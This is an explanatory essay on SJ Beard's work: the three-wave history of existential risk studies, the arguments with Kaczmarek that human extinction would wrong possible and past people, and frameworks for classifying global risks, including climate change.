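# SJ Beard on the ethics, methods and history of existential risk studies

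## Who SJ Beard is, and how they tell the history of the field

SJ Beard is a philosopher in Cambridge, England, who works on risks that could end humanity or ruin its future. They hold a doctorate from the London School of Economics on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that asks how many people there should be and what we owe to people not yet born. According to an older profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Beard then joined a population ethics project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before moving to Cambridge. By May 2017, when Talking Humanities published *The philosopher who tries to do things the Athenian way*, they were a postdoctoral researcher at CSER and a candidate in the coming general election. In an interview with CSER, Beard said they reached the subject "somewhat by accident". They wanted to make their philosophy practical,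 which led them to global population, then to arguments about future generations, and then to human extinction.

Profiles differ on Beard's current post. Several, including *Dr SJ Beard* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), still list them as CSER's Academic Programme Manager. Beard wrote the newest profile, Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, in the first person, and it mentions their autumn 2025 book, *Existential Hope*. It lists them as a Research Affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now houses CSER. They are also a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and teach AI strategy with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

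### Three terms

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second part includes cases where people survive, such as a civilisation that collapses and can never rebuild, or one that stops developing far short of what it could have become.

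A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives it. Researchers set different minimums for that harm. A 2016 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the minimum at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. Cremades (2026), summarising a new survey of emerging threats, sets it at the deaths of roughly a quarter, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy and government.

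Existential risk studies is the academic field that investigates existential risks and how to reduce them. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date its start to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who has also written a history of ideas about human extinction. The chapter's title comes from Bostrom, who wrote that wars, epidemics and famines may be "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since none has changed humanity's long-term fate.

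### Before the field existed

Beard and Torres borrow the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and divide the field's history into three "waves", preceded by a long prehistory. They distinguish the waves by how each wave's members define the key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use.

People have always told stories about the end of the world, but in nearly all of them humanity carries on, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea that natural causes might make our species extinct came late, and Beard and Torres give four reasons. Naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Most naturalists also saw humans as separate from the rest of nature until Darwin. Religion dominated thinking about humanity's fate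 into the 19th century. And until the second half of the 20th century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running-down of the universe under the second law of thermodynamics.

Writers were the first to imagine human extinction. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville described a humanity dwindling through infertility in 1805. Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), probably influenced by the Tambora eruption the year before, imagined a lifeless Earth, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) everyone but the narrator dies, mostly of plague. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote the first account of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Byron also mused about planetary defence, with men using steam to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Fiction is a flawed guide because authors choose disasters that make good stories, which Bostrom calls the "good-story bias".

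After 1945 scientists began to raise alarms about their own fields. Physicists and their allies warned about nuclear fallout, most famously in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, and the Club of Rome about the limits to economic growth. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had blocked sunlight and killed the dinosaurs. That made it easier to believe, a few years later, that soot from burning cities might block sunlight and kill us too.

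The field learned from these scientists to study risks one cause at a time, an approach Beard and Torres call "etiological". The researcher starts with one trigger and traces how it leads to disaster. For example, nuclear war starts firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, and the soot causes famine. The obvious remedy is then to prevent the trigger. Many concerned scientists distrusted other remedies, such as civil defence or famine relief, partly because they might not work and partly because they might make the dangerous research look safer. Beard and Torres admire this stance in campaigners but consider it too narrow for managing risk.

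### The first wave, from 2002

Bostrom's paper brought together threats that others had mostly studied separately and measured them all against one standard, the loss of humanity's potential. That standard drew on two views. Total utilitarianism holds that right acts maximise total well-being, so creating happy people counts as a gain. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, perhaps until they become "posthuman".

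Together, these views make the stakes enormous. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted ten million years on Earth. Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters. If it has 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there in every century. If computers could run minds as valuable as ours, the figure rises to 10³⁸.

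Bostrom sorted existential risks by how the story ends:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or a deliberate act.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts until the things we value have vanished or all but vanished.

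Three of the four endings make sense only to someone who already accepts the transhumanist goal. For example, a million contented years of ordinary human life would count as a crunch. Bostrom's practical rule, "Maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids all four.

The first wave mostly kept the cause-by-cause approach, with separate studies of threats such as volcanoes, engineered plagues and self-copying nanomachines. It added anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from where and when we find ourselves. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. If only 200 billion will ever live, a person picked at random has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If 100 trillion will ever live, the chance is one in a thousand. Finding ourselves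 this early therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter history over the longer one by 500. The argument depends on whether we may treat ourselves as a random draw from all humans who will ever exist. Beard and Torres report that the field widely accepted such arguments and that outsiders were generally sceptical.

Beard's main complaint about this wave is that most people do not want to fill the galaxy with posthumans and will think a field with that aim absurd. That aim also limited researchers to a short list of technological dangers, because the technologies that might bring about the transhumanist future seemed the most likely to kill us.

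### The second wave, after 2009

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. It first focused on global poverty. Some members then reasoned that if most people who will ever live are still to come, the largest benefits lie in the future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead developed this position, longtermism, most fully in a 2013 doctoral thesis. The new wave kept the aim of maximising value, and most of its members leaned towards utilitarianism, but it did not require anyone to be a transhumanist.

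Its definition of existential risk changed accordingly. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's *expected* value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. They had in mind cases such as a global totalitarian state that oppresses everyone for a time and then falls. Bostrom's definition has trouble counting this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers and its potential is never permanently lost. On the new definition, the regime's arrival was an existential catastrophe if it left humanity only a one in ten chance of a good future, even though things turned out well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called the opposite, an event that greatly raises expected value, "existential hope".

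The second wave was less interested in sorting risks by type than in ranking them as causes, according to how important, neglected and tractable they were. This explains why so many of its members turned to AI, and in particular to the problem of giving a superintelligent machine goals that match human values. Beard and Torres point out that these members thought an extra researcher would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate change, where many people already worked. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of disaster. Biological risks became a higher priority for similar reasons.

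The method also came from expected value. Bostrom supposed that the future might hold 10⁵⁴ years of experience, and gave that estimate a 1% chance of being right. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then be worth more than a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The expected gain is 10³² years of life, about ten orders of magnitude more than the comparison needs. Critics take such results as a reason to doubt the premises. If tiny chances of vast rewards always outweigh smaller, surer ones, you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical happiness in return, a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

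For these calculations, researchers needed probabilities of events that had never happened. They adopted the Bayesian view, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something and changes with new evidence. They surveyed experts, built simple models, or published their own best guesses.

Money may have been this wave's largest contribution. Beard and Torres say effective altruism supported the Future of Humanity Institute and helped found the Future of Life Institute and CSER. They also suspect that some researchers kept quiet about the movement's faults for fear of losing funding, though they admit this is hard to verify.

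### The third wave

As the field grew, ecologists, earth scientists, lawyers and disaster researchers joined it and brought their own ways of working. Beard and Torres group this work into a third wave, in which researchers treat existential risk as emerging from complex systems with feedback loops, so that a single trigger explains little.

An early example is a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh. They combined the field's ideas with the "planetary boundaries" framework, which sets limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's systems, and asked how much change human society could absorb before suffering an irreversible loss. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrowed a distinction from disaster studies. A hazard is the event that strikes us, such as a huge volcanic eruption. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets it kill us, such as farming that fails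 everywhere at once, and an exposure is the link between the two, here the loss of sunlight around the world. So a modest shock could destroy a badly weakened society, and removing one great hazard after another may do little to reduce the danger. Also in 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER classified risks by the critical systems they damage, how the harm spreads, and why people fail to prevent it.

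Some members of this wave keep Bostrom's definition of existential risk, some speak only of extinction or collapse, and others prefer the broader term "global catastrophic risk". They are pluralists about values, and many reject the idea that we should maximise the value of the future. One proposal replaces "importance" in the effective altruists' ranking of problems with three more descriptive questions: how widely and for how long a problem would be felt, how soon it will arrive, and whether civilisation can avoid facing it at all. Climate change scores high on all three, unlike self-copying nanomachines.

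Beard and Torres take Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher who also campaigns on population, as a notable starting point for the ethical shift. In a 2019 paper, Kuhlemann divided catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. A sexy risk is neat, meaning that it is clear which experts should study it. It also strikes suddenly and comes from technology, which flatters our sense of human cleverness. Runaway AI is the typical example. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, builds up so slowly that people forget what normal used to look like, and grows out of ordinary behaviour such as having children and earning a living. Examples include soil erosion, loss of species, shortage of fresh water and overpopulation. Such risks might cause extinction, but they are much more likely to cause something terrible short of it. A researcher who cares chiefly about lost future generations can therefore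 set them aside, but one who cares about harm to living people, as Kuhlemann does, cannot.

The categories do not fit every case. An asteroid impact, for example, is neat and sudden but is not caused by technology. The distinction has still lasted as a remark about what attracts researchers, and in the interview with CSER, Beard recommends Kuhlemann's paper to newcomers as one of the field's classics.

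### The same history, told through people

Beard told the story differently with Rachel Bronson, who then headed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) follows the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin* has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks we are to destroying ourselves. Their history gives only a few paragraphs to the scholars who fill the second half of "Ripples" and covers campaigners in their place.

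The clock began at seven minutes to midnight. It moved to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs. Veterans of the Manhattan Project had founded the *Bulletin* in 1945. In 1957 Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which kept Soviet and Western scientists talking and did groundwork for several arms treaties. Russell also backed mass civil disobedience. Martin Luther King tied disarmament to racial justice, and indigenous peoples resisted the use of their land for nuclear tests and uranium mines. "Ripples" barely covers any of these protests.

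Beard and Bronson give the most weight to nuclear winter, which they think may be the case where scientists' concern about existential risk most directly influenced world policy. Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled the effect of soot from burning cities. Sagan then took the results to a Sunday magazine before the journal *Science* had published them. Both this and the crude modelling annoyed many scientists. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. A 1987 treaty removed 2,692 missiles, and another treaty followed in 1991. The Doomsday Clock went back to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever stood, though by early 2023 it was at 90 seconds. It is hard to say how much Sagan contributed to the treaties, since the Cold War was ending at the same time, and Beard and Bronson allow that political leaders may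 have brought them about.

They draw several lessons:

- People forget that a global catastrophe is possible, so someone has to keep repeating it.
- Researchers must model disasters that nobody has seen, because waiting for observations would cost too much.
- Scientists should publish what they find and argue for it in public, across political divides, even when that brings controversy.
- They should keep saying that the pace of science carries risks as well as benefits, and accept that diplomats, governments and citizens must help to manage it.
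- They need closer ties with the public, including grassroots movements and sometimes civil disobedience.

The clock is an odd measure of success for this history to use, because it records the judgement of the board of the *Bulletin*, one of the history's main subjects. The two chapters also differ in how they treat the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres call the estimate "of little scientific or academic value", although they grant that it drew attention to the subject. Beard and Bronson write that later events have borne out Rees's pessimism.

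### How well the three waves hold up

Beard and Torres place themselves "squarely" in the third wave, which matters when reading their history, because it leads from narrow beginnings to their own position. But they caution that the waves are not schools or social groups, that later waves have not replaced earlier ones, and that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any change of mind.

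The waves work better for sorting papers than for sorting people, because Bostrom's work appears in all three. The first wave begins with his 2002 paper, and his arithmetic illustrates the second. His 2019 paper on civilisation's vulnerability to new technology is among the third wave's classifications, although Beard and Torres remark that he still thinks in terms of hazards.

The third wave is also the least like a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Its members share an interest in systems and a dislike of the cause-by-cause approach, but no definition or ethical theory. Even the interest in systems is older than the scheme suggests. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* modelled population, industry, pollution and resources together in 1972. Beard and Torres mention those models in their prehistory, and then describe the concerned scientists' frameworks as usually simplistic.

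In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas whom Beard cites for their four reasons, starts further back and asks instead when people became able to think of extinction as a loss. He places this change in the Enlightenment. Earlier thinkers tended to assume that nature leaves no gaps, so that if humans vanished, beings like us would exist elsewhere or arise again. Only people who had given up that assumption could see that everything we value might disappear with us. On this account, the main change was philosophical and came well before the atomic bomb. 2002 can still be the date when a field began to form, but Bostrom's paper comes late in the history of the idea.

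"Ripples" stops at 2020, and the institutions it covers have since fared very differently. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute that year, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. Ough quotes the institute's closing complaint about "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. CSER continues as one of three research centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Future of Life Institute still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its concerns, but its home page is now mostly about AI.

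Effective altruism fell into disgrace along with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main donors, but has lately recovered some standing. In the blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, nescio13 (2026), a critic of longtermism, says the movement's supporters feel vindicated by the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic, which they expect to release a lot of money for charity.

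Researchers also continue to work in the style of the third wave. The survey that Cremades summarised in November 2026 ranks 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe. Five centre on AI and six on climate change, and nearly all depend on whether governments and international bodies can respond. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems ranks first, and the weakness of states ranks second.

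## Why human extinction would be wrong

Human extinction could be bad in two ways. One is the process of going extinct. If a war or a plague kills everyone, billions of people die early, many in pain. The other is the state of being extinct, in which no one ever lives again. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of later people is a further loss and, if it is, for whom.

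In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who has influenced Beard most, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Yet Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and human history could continue.

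Total utilitarians can easily explain why human extinction would be wrong, since the people it prevented from existing would have been happy and their happiness would have counted. But many people think that, although we have reason to make existing people happy, we have no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, a colleague at CSER, wrote two papers for such readers, who believe that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.

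### What Beard takes from Parfit

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard calls Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* their favourite book. They read it from cover to cover while looking for a thesis topic, and wrote their thesis on its last part, about future generations. At a prize ceremony in Stockholm, Beard asked Parfit to discuss their ideas with them, and he said no. He later read the thesis, called it brilliant and invited them to Oxford.

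The first of two puzzles in that part of the book is the non-identity problem. We usually think that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. But who comes into existence depends on exactly when people conceive, so any large policy affects who will exist. Suppose that if a country conserves its resources, 100 people in the next century will have lives worth 80 points each. If it uses the resources up, 100 *different* people will have lives worth 40 points each, which are still well worth living. Using them up seems clearly worse, yet none of the poorer people can complain, because they would never have existed under the other policy. Extinction is the extreme case, because there would be no later people for it to be worse for.

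We could instead ignore who the people are and add up their well-being, but this leads to the second puzzle, the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 points each, total one trillion points. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one point each, total two trillion, so the second world counts as better. However happy a population is, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living will always count as better. Using the average is no better, because if one person lives in agony at minus 100 points, adding a billion people at minus 99 raises the average.

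Parfit spent decades looking for "Theory X", a theory of population ethics that would avoid such results. Other philosophers have argued that no such theory is possible. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit left behind all the components the theory needs.

The idea Beard uses most comes from Parfit's last paper, which he submitted as an unfinished draft on 1 January 2017, the day before he died. In it he proposed that existing can be *good for* me without being *better for* me than never existing. If I never exist, nobody is worse off, but nothing is good for me either. One outcome can then be worse than another because it benefits people less, even if nobody in it is worse off. In the example above, using up the resources is worse because it gives 100 people 40 points each when we could have given 100 people 80 points each.

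This deals with the non-identity problem, but if we just add the benefits together, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Parfit therefore proposed that an outcome is also better in one way if it benefits *each* person more. He did not think this was enough by itself to avoid the conclusion. Beard told Hear This Idea that they find the proposal brilliant and that "the vast majority of people think it makes no sense whatsoever".

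### Do possible people have claims on us?

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) applies the proposal to contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The reasons for rejecting a principle must come from individuals' own interests, so more happiness in the universe is not a sufficient reason.

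Two contractualists, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, think that human extinction would be wrong but hold that the loss of possible future lives is not part of what makes it wrong. Finneron-Burns points to the harm to people who already exist, such as early death. Frick holds that humanity as a whole has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with these explanations of why extinction would be wrong, but they argue against the claim that a contractualist must leave possible people out.

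Finneron-Burns argues that we wrong people by ignoring their interests when a principle burdens them. If a principle allows us not to create someone and we follow it, that person never exists, and so bears no burden and cannot object.

One possible reply is that never existing is like having a life worth zero, so that missing out on a good life is a real burden. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this reply. Countless possible people would then have a complaint against almost anything we did, and hardly any principle would survive. Their own argument goes as follows:

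1. People have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens.
2. A good life benefits the person who lives it, even though it is not better for them than never existing.
3. The reason for rejecting a principle can come from the person in the outcome where they *do* exist and are glad of it.
4. A contractualist can therefore hold that we wrong possible people by denying them good lives, and that this is part of why extinction would be wrong.

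The argument depends mostly on its third step. Finneron-Burns looks for victims in the world that results from our choice, and there are none. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that she begs the question by allowing only burdens to count. Their objection is fair, but it does not show that missed benefits count. They also blur their own distinction by calling a missed existence "a kind of harm" just after saying that it is not worse for anyone. Other philosophers still defend the opposite view. Melinda Roberts, for example, argues in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023) that we can make things morally worse only by making them worse for someone who does or will exist.

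Finneron-Burns also argues that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek answer with the case of a miserable life. If we create someone whose life is worse than nothing, most of us think we have wronged them, although they had no interests beforehand. So whether we wrong someone depends on the kind of life they would have. This supports the second premise, but the two cases are not quite parallel, because the miserable person exists and can complain.

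Her third objection is that strong enough claims to existence would make every action wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek usefully reply that claims to come into existence differ in kind from claims to be better off, so we may give priority to claims to be better off. The difficulty is choosing how much priority to give them, because too little doesn't answer the objection and too much means that possible people's claims hardly ever affect what we should do.

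Frick instead defends what the economist and philosopher John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick gives three reasons for it, and Beard and Kaczmarek answer each.

The first reason is that it fits the common belief that we have a reason not to create a miserable person, but no reason to create a happy one just because they would be happy. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this belief partly reflects the idea that people should be free to decide whether to become parents.

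The second reason is that we ignore possible people in practice. When we make roads safer, we count the lives saved but not the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we ignore happy and unhappy descendants alike, whereas on Frick's view the unhappy ones should count. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 descendants have good lives and ten have terrible ones. If only the ten count, the descendants make the road scheme look worse, even though most of them are happy. Beard and Kaczmarek think we ignore descendants because we have no idea how their lives will go. When we do know, as with genetic screening, we take future people's well-being into account. But screening is a poor test because someone can be neutral about adding people and still care how well the people who do come to exist will live, as Beard and Kaczmarek say earlier in the paper.

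Frick's last reason is that neutrality helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that every theory in this area has some ugly result. For example, if no future lives counted, a future full of suffering people would be no worse than one full of happy people.

They admit that none of this could *force* a contractualist to change their mind. They show at most that contractualists may count possible people if they want to.

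### What we owe to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard start instead with people who really existed, the forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. They argue that extinction would wrong these forebears even if everyone alive agreed to it.

Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his liver, which will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most of us feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. The full argument can be put like this:

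1. Many past people went beyond their duty and made great sacrifices to benefit those who came after them.
2. If someone makes such a sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable you to achieve a greater good, you wrong them by failing to promote that good. Kaczmarek and Beard call this the Unfinished Business Account.
3. Extinction would make past sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been.
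4. Causing extinction would therefore wrong the people who made them, though other reasons might still outweigh this wrong.

Kaczmarek and Beard accept that squandering a sacrifice is in no way *worse* for past people, but they think that we can wrong someone without harming them. This would answer the objection that we cannot wrong the dead because nothing we do now can hurt them. Jeff's case does not show that the dead can be wronged, since Michael is presumably still alive when Jeff starts to drink. But if Michael had died in the operation, Jeff's drinking would hardly seem more excusable. Finneron-Burns also allows that the dead can be wronged, since she says that we can wrong anyone who "did, does or will actually exist".

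In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns raises other objections, one of which is that we cannot betray the trust of people with whom we never agreed anything. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will save it for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, she thinks they have betrayed no trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray my trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask. I trusted them to respond to moral reasons, not to obey my wishes. Similarly, we do not have to carry out the wishes of ancestors who made sacrifices for bad causes, such as conquering someone else's land. It is still odd that a stranger can place me under a duty by giving me something I never asked for. Kaczmarek and Beard say the duty cannot require a greater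 sacrifice than the benefactor made, and that for it to be decisive, it should broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life.

Finneron-Burns also asks when a sacrifice counts as worthwhile. Someone who died to end slavery seems to have achieved a great deal already, whether or not humanity lasts another million years. Kaczmarek and Beard admit that their first paper was "muddled" on this point. They now say that worthwhileness comes in degrees and that it is always better for a sacrifice to become more worthwhile. The strength of our duty to make it so depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the duty fits burdens we are already disposed to accept. This answers the objection, but it also means that we can never quite fulfil the duty.

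Her most serious objection concerns who would benefit if humanity survived. If future people would, the argument assumes that existing can benefit someone, which many of its intended readers doubt. Kaczmarek and Beard agree that they assume this but deny that it begs the question. They reply that those readers need only believe that *failing* to provide this benefit does not wrong the person who never exists, and can still accept that a good life is good for whoever lives it. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, extinction wrongs the dead, whose sacrifices could have made those lives possible.

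Kaczmarek and Beard give two replies to people who deny that existence can benefit anyone. First, we already say that a miserable life harms the person who lives it, so it would be arbitrary to deny that a good one can benefit them. Second, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov helped to avert nuclear war during the Cold War, and people now alive are rightly grateful to them, even though most would never have existed if war had broken out and so are not better off than they would have been. This example gives the argument some support, though some of the gratitude may be on behalf of people who were alive at the time, or for an outcome that was good without being good for anyone in particular.

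### Extinction by childlessness

The hardest case for arguments against extinction is one in which nobody suffers. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last generation lives comfortably to an old age. Finneron-Burns's main reason against extinction doesn't apply, because nobody dies early. Frick can still object that something of final value has ended.

Beard and Kaczmarek's argument about possible people implies that those who could have had good lives may have a claim against the last generation. But living people have a strong claim not to become parents against their will, and Beard and Kaczmarek allow such claims to take priority. They also observe that many people think nobody who does not want children should ever have to have them. Their argument therefore gives the last generation a reason to keep humanity going, but probably not a duty to do so.

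The argument about the dead was meant for this case, since Kaczmarek and Beard say that a unanimous choice to go extinct would be wrong. Their limits on the duty make that conclusion less secure. Raising a child takes years, and for someone who does not want one, it conflicts with their idea of a good life. Some of our forebears gave up far more than that, so the first limit may not matter, but the second does. The argument is much stronger against people who would like to have children but do not care whether humanity continues. It is also stronger against any extinction that we could prevent without asking anyone to become a parent.

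### How much priority this gives to preventing extinction

For a total utilitarian, preventing extinction matters more if more happy people could live after us, which is why Bostrom gave so much weight to tiny reductions in risk in his calculations. Hear This Idea gives a rough calculation by Nick Beckstead. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, its expected future is at least ten billion years. The introductory essay *Population Ethics* concludes that, on the total view, reducing existential risk is one of the main moral issues we face.

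In an abstract on the Queen's University website, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects to the total view's account of why extinction would be wrong. A huge dystopia might contain more net happiness than a smaller utopia, so a total utilitarian would have more reason to save the dystopia, which seems backwards.

Neither of Beard and Kaczmarek's arguments supports the same priority. Contractualists compare the claims of individuals, so a trillion possible people do not automatically outweigh a few living ones. However, Emil Andersson, Gustaf Arrhenius and Tim Campbell argue in the Institute for Futures Studies volume that contractualists cannot avoid adding claims together without running into worse problems. In the argument about the dead, future lives matter because they make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and the burden on us limits what we must do. This could justify a serious effort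 to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, which would also protect living people, but not large sacrifices to reduce risk by a billionth of a percentage point.

The argument about the dead also applies to disasters that humanity survives. If a lasting tyranny replaced the world's democracies, it would squander the sacrifices of everyone who fought for them, even if the population kept growing. A total utilitarian could condemn the tyranny only by showing that it would reduce total well-being.

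The gap between the views may be smaller in practice. Katie Steele, in the same Institute for Futures Studies volume, argues that conclusions about distant threats do not depend much on total utilitarianism. Even people who are neutral about adding lives must consider who may exist later when they judge how strong their reasons are. But Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the weight extinction risk should get against other priorities may depend on how good survival would be, and Beard and Kaczmarek give no figure for that in their two arguments.

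Kaczmarek and Beard suggest how the duty could grow. People who doubt that they owe anything to possible people can still see that future lives could be wonderful, and this may inspire them to make sacrifices of their own. If humanity then died out through carelessness, it would wrong the people who made those sacrifices too.

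## How to classify global risks and estimate their likelihood

Most lists of global risks are lists of causes, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids, climate change and AI. This makes it easy to decide which specialists should study which risk. Beard objects that the cause explains only part of a catastrophe, because the same event can do little harm to one society and ruin another.

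### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A solar storm illustrates the three terms that Liu, Lauta and Maas took from disaster studies. The hazard is the storm. The exposure is the network of power lines and satellites through which it reaches us, and the vulnerability is our dependence on electricity for water, food and medicine. In 1859 a very large storm, the Carrington event, mainly disrupted the telegraph. A storm of the same size could do far more damage today because our exposure and vulnerability have grown.

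Someone who works cause by cause would mostly ask how often such storms happen, which is worth knowing. But nobody can prevent them, so the useful remedies reduce vulnerability and exposure, for example by keeping spare transformers or making sure that water pumps can run without the grid. Vulnerabilities can also lie in institutions and culture, for instance when nobody has the authority to respond, or when people distrust those who do. But every society has countless weaknesses, so researchers still have to imagine what might strike to decide which of them could be fatal.

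Beard also uses a scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues, which Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The scheme classifies a threat by the critical system it pushes beyond safe limits, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent it.

In a pandemic, the critical systems include the human body and hospitals. The disease spreads through travel and ordinary contact, and prevention might fail because a government hides the first cases. The scheme also shows what different triggers have in common. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, so a way to grow food without much sun would help in all three.

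### Climate change as a worked example

In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt, Tzachor and colleagues (2021) apply these ideas to climate change, which fits the cause-by-cause approach badly. They accept climate science but complain that nobody has set out a clear and credible way in which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They argue that climate researchers should start from the catastrophe and work backwards, as scientists did with nuclear winter when they showed that a catastrophe was possible before working out how many explosions it would take.

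Most earlier estimates use emissions to calculate average warming, then use that warming to predict damage. For example, heat stress could become a serious problem in some regions at about 7°C of warming and for most of the world's people at about 11°C. Beard, Holt and colleagues find three faults in this approach. Average temperature doesn't capture changes in rainfall, ocean acidity and extreme weather. The models work best for conditions close to today's. The approach also leaves out people's responses to the damage, which may make it better or worse.

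People live in almost every environment on Earth, so a change has to be unusual to threaten all of them. The paper gives four ways in which it could be:

- It is so profound that people cannot adapt.
- It is so fast that they cannot adapt in time.
- It is so complex that they cannot coordinate well enough.
- It works against their efforts to adapt.

Beard, Holt and colleagues doubt that greenhouse warming would meet either of the first two conditions, so the danger would have to come from the others. To look for it, they first ask how far people have disturbed the Earth's systems as a whole, then use the classifications above to trace the effects on humanity, and finally look at what stops governments from acting.

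Their main new idea is the "global systems death spiral", in which collapsing social and ecological systems make each other worse. For example, failed harvests might lead to conflict, and a government at war might stop protecting its forests and soils, which would lead to more failed harvests. If each round of damage causes another 80% as large, the total comes to five times the first shock (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If each round causes another at least as large, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it.

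One critic thought the paper overstated the direct threat to food. Expected losses for major crops are up to about 20% at five degrees of warming, and better farming might more than make up for them. One of the paper's authors replied that its concern was how a shock spreads through connected systems, not whether climate change is a catastrophe by itself. That describes the paper's aim fairly, but the objection still matters because some feedback dampens shocks, as when high food prices lead farmers to plant more. To show that a shock is likely to spiral, researchers would have to measure which effects are stronger, and the paper offers only a framework for doing so.

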